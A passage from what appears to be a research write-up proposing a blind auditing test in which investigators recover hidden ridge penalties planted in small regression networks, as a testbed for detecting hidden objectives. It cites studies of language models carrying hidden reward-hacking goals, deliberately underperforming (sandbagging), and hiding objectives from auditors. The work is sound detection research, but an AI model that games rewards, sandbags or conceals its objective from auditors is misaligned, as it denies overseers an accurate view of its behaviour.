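The shifted centre and the short task list score best. Both networks can reach the lowest training loss, and an exact formula predicts the errors of each on new tasks. The evidence is stronger for the list, because Raventós and colleagues have already compared such networks with dMMSE on new tasks, while the shifted centre still needs that kind of experiment. But an experimenter can vary the direction and length of μ continuously, which gives detectors a richer target than a single number.

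The noise shift meets nearly the same standards, but its only hidden quantity is λ, and a poor solver can behave as if it had the wrong λ. The noise shift is better used with the shifted centre than alone, because μ has little influence unless the penalty is large.

These three levers are limited because the inner objective agrees with the training loss, so a detector could calculate it from the training distribution alone. A long task list avoids this problem but is less reliable, because the threshold varies between setups and the network may eventually stop using ridge regression.

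The frozen solver comes closest to meeting the definition of an optimizer, especially when it uses an iterative algorithm such as conjugate gradients. But Hubinger and colleagues reserve "mesa-optimization" for cases in which the base optimizer finds a model that is itself an optimizer, and here a designer supplied both the solver and its penalty. The frozen solver is most useful for calibrating detection methods, since a method that can't find a penalty stored in a single known parameter is unlikely to find one spread across many layers.

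The teacher method is the most flexible way to make λ or μ wrong for the network's data, but it belongs at the lowest level of the realism scale, along with the frozen solver. Networks with few layers and networks trained on a small region fail the most basic requirement, because nobody can write down what they minimize.

### A proposal for a blind test

No version of the test proposed below appears to have been published for regression networks. The test most resembles auditing games, in which investigators examine a language model without knowing its planted flaw. In an earlier game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective.

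*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform, explains why auditing games rarely produce detection rates. Its game had ten model organisms and one team of auditors, who couldn't repeat it once they knew the answers. Regression networks are small enough to train in large numbers, so organizers can make new ones for every round.

1. *Train the networks.* Train 60 networks in 8 dimensions with one architecture. Draw each penalty at random between 0.25 and 16 on a logarithmic scale. Give half the networks a centre μ of length 2 in a random direction and the other half a centre of zero.
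2. *Use two recipes.* Train half of each group on true labels, with τ² = 1 and noise variance equal to the chosen penalty. Train the rest on the answers of a ridge teacher with that penalty, using data for which the best penalty is 1. Most of the teacher-trained networks then have a penalty that is wrong for their own data.
3. *Measure the ground truth.* Fit λ and μ to each network's predictions, because training may miss the intended values. Exclude any network that doesn't follow one ridge objective on new contexts, and report how many failed. Africa and Mani likewise excluded runs in which training had not produced the intended flaw.
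4. *Add decoys.* Include ten networks trained on short task lists. The correct answer for these is that no ridge objective fits.
5. *Hand over the weights.* Auditors get the weights, the architecture and the input format, but no training data, noise levels or recipes. They return an estimate of λ and μ for each network, or report that neither exists.

The score for λ is the number of doublings between the estimate and the truth, so if the truth is 4, estimates of 2 and 8 are both wrong by one doubling. An auditor who always answers 2 would be wrong by 1.5 doublings on average. The score for μ is the distance between the estimated and true centres. A third score compares the predictions of the recovered objective with those of the true one on contexts of 8 examples. At the baseline noise, if the centre is zero and the true penalty is 4, an estimate of 2 gives a mean squared difference of 0.15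 and an estimate of 0.25 gives 0.76. With this score, auditors lose few points for errors that hardly affect behaviour.

If the errors have a standard deviation of about one doubling, the average error over 60 networks would have a standard error of 0.13 doublings. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful method from a constant guess, but ten model organisms might not give enough precision.

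Two comparison groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would get only the training distributions. It could calculate λ exactly for the networks trained on true labels, but for those trained by a teacher it would answer 1 and be wrong by about 1.7 doublings on average. The other group could query the networks but not inspect their internals. It would probably do very well, because a regression network's penalty is so easy to infer from its outputs. An internal method would have to match this second group's accuracy, or need far fewer queries, to be worth using.

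A harder version would withhold the weights and provide only activations from before the last layers, recorded on contexts of 64 examples. On these contexts, networks with very different penalties make nearly the same predictions, so the auditors would have to infer λ from the internal computation. Szablewski and colleagues took a similar precaution by excluding prompts related to the quirk from their steering tests. They also found that their tools generally worked better with access to a reference model, which auditors of real systems may not have. Only half the auditors should therefore receive a baseline network for comparison.

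### What could carry over to language models

The most transferable result would probably be about training recipes. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that their matched organisms still differed slightly in behaviour, which might explain some of the differences in how easily their tools found the quirks. Researchers can match regression networks much more closely by comparing their predictions over the whole range of contexts. If a detector still found λ = 4 more easily in networks trained by a teacher than in those trained on noisy labels, the difference would have to come from the networks' internals. This would show more clearly that the recipe matters, in networks small enough for researchers to find out why.

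Failures would also be informative. If a general method such as probing, activation patching or comparing weights can't recover one number from a small network with a known formula, it deserves little confidence on a much larger network. This applies only to methods that can run on both. Activation oracles produce text about a language model's activations, and the logit lens maps activations to vocabulary, so neither has an obvious use on a network that outputs a single number.

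Success is weaker evidence because a ridge penalty affects almost every prediction the network makes, while a language model's objective might influence only a few decisions. The auditors in the blind test also know the form of the answer, which nobody knows for a language model. De la Fuente and Conmy found that lessons carried over between toy models, model organisms and alignment training, but their toy models were language models with simple trained behaviours. Their result is encouraging for transfer between similar systems but provides little evidence about transfer from regression.

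Regression networks can't show how likely dangerous misalignment is. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* lists a misaligned goal, deception and awareness of being in training among the components of the scenarios it describes. A mismatched regressor has at most a rudimentary form of the first and lacks the other two. The detection rate in a blind test on such regressors therefore can't be used to estimate how often auditors would catch a language model that was trying to hide its objective. A detector that does well should next be tested on language models with planted objectives, built in several ways and trained to resist questioning.
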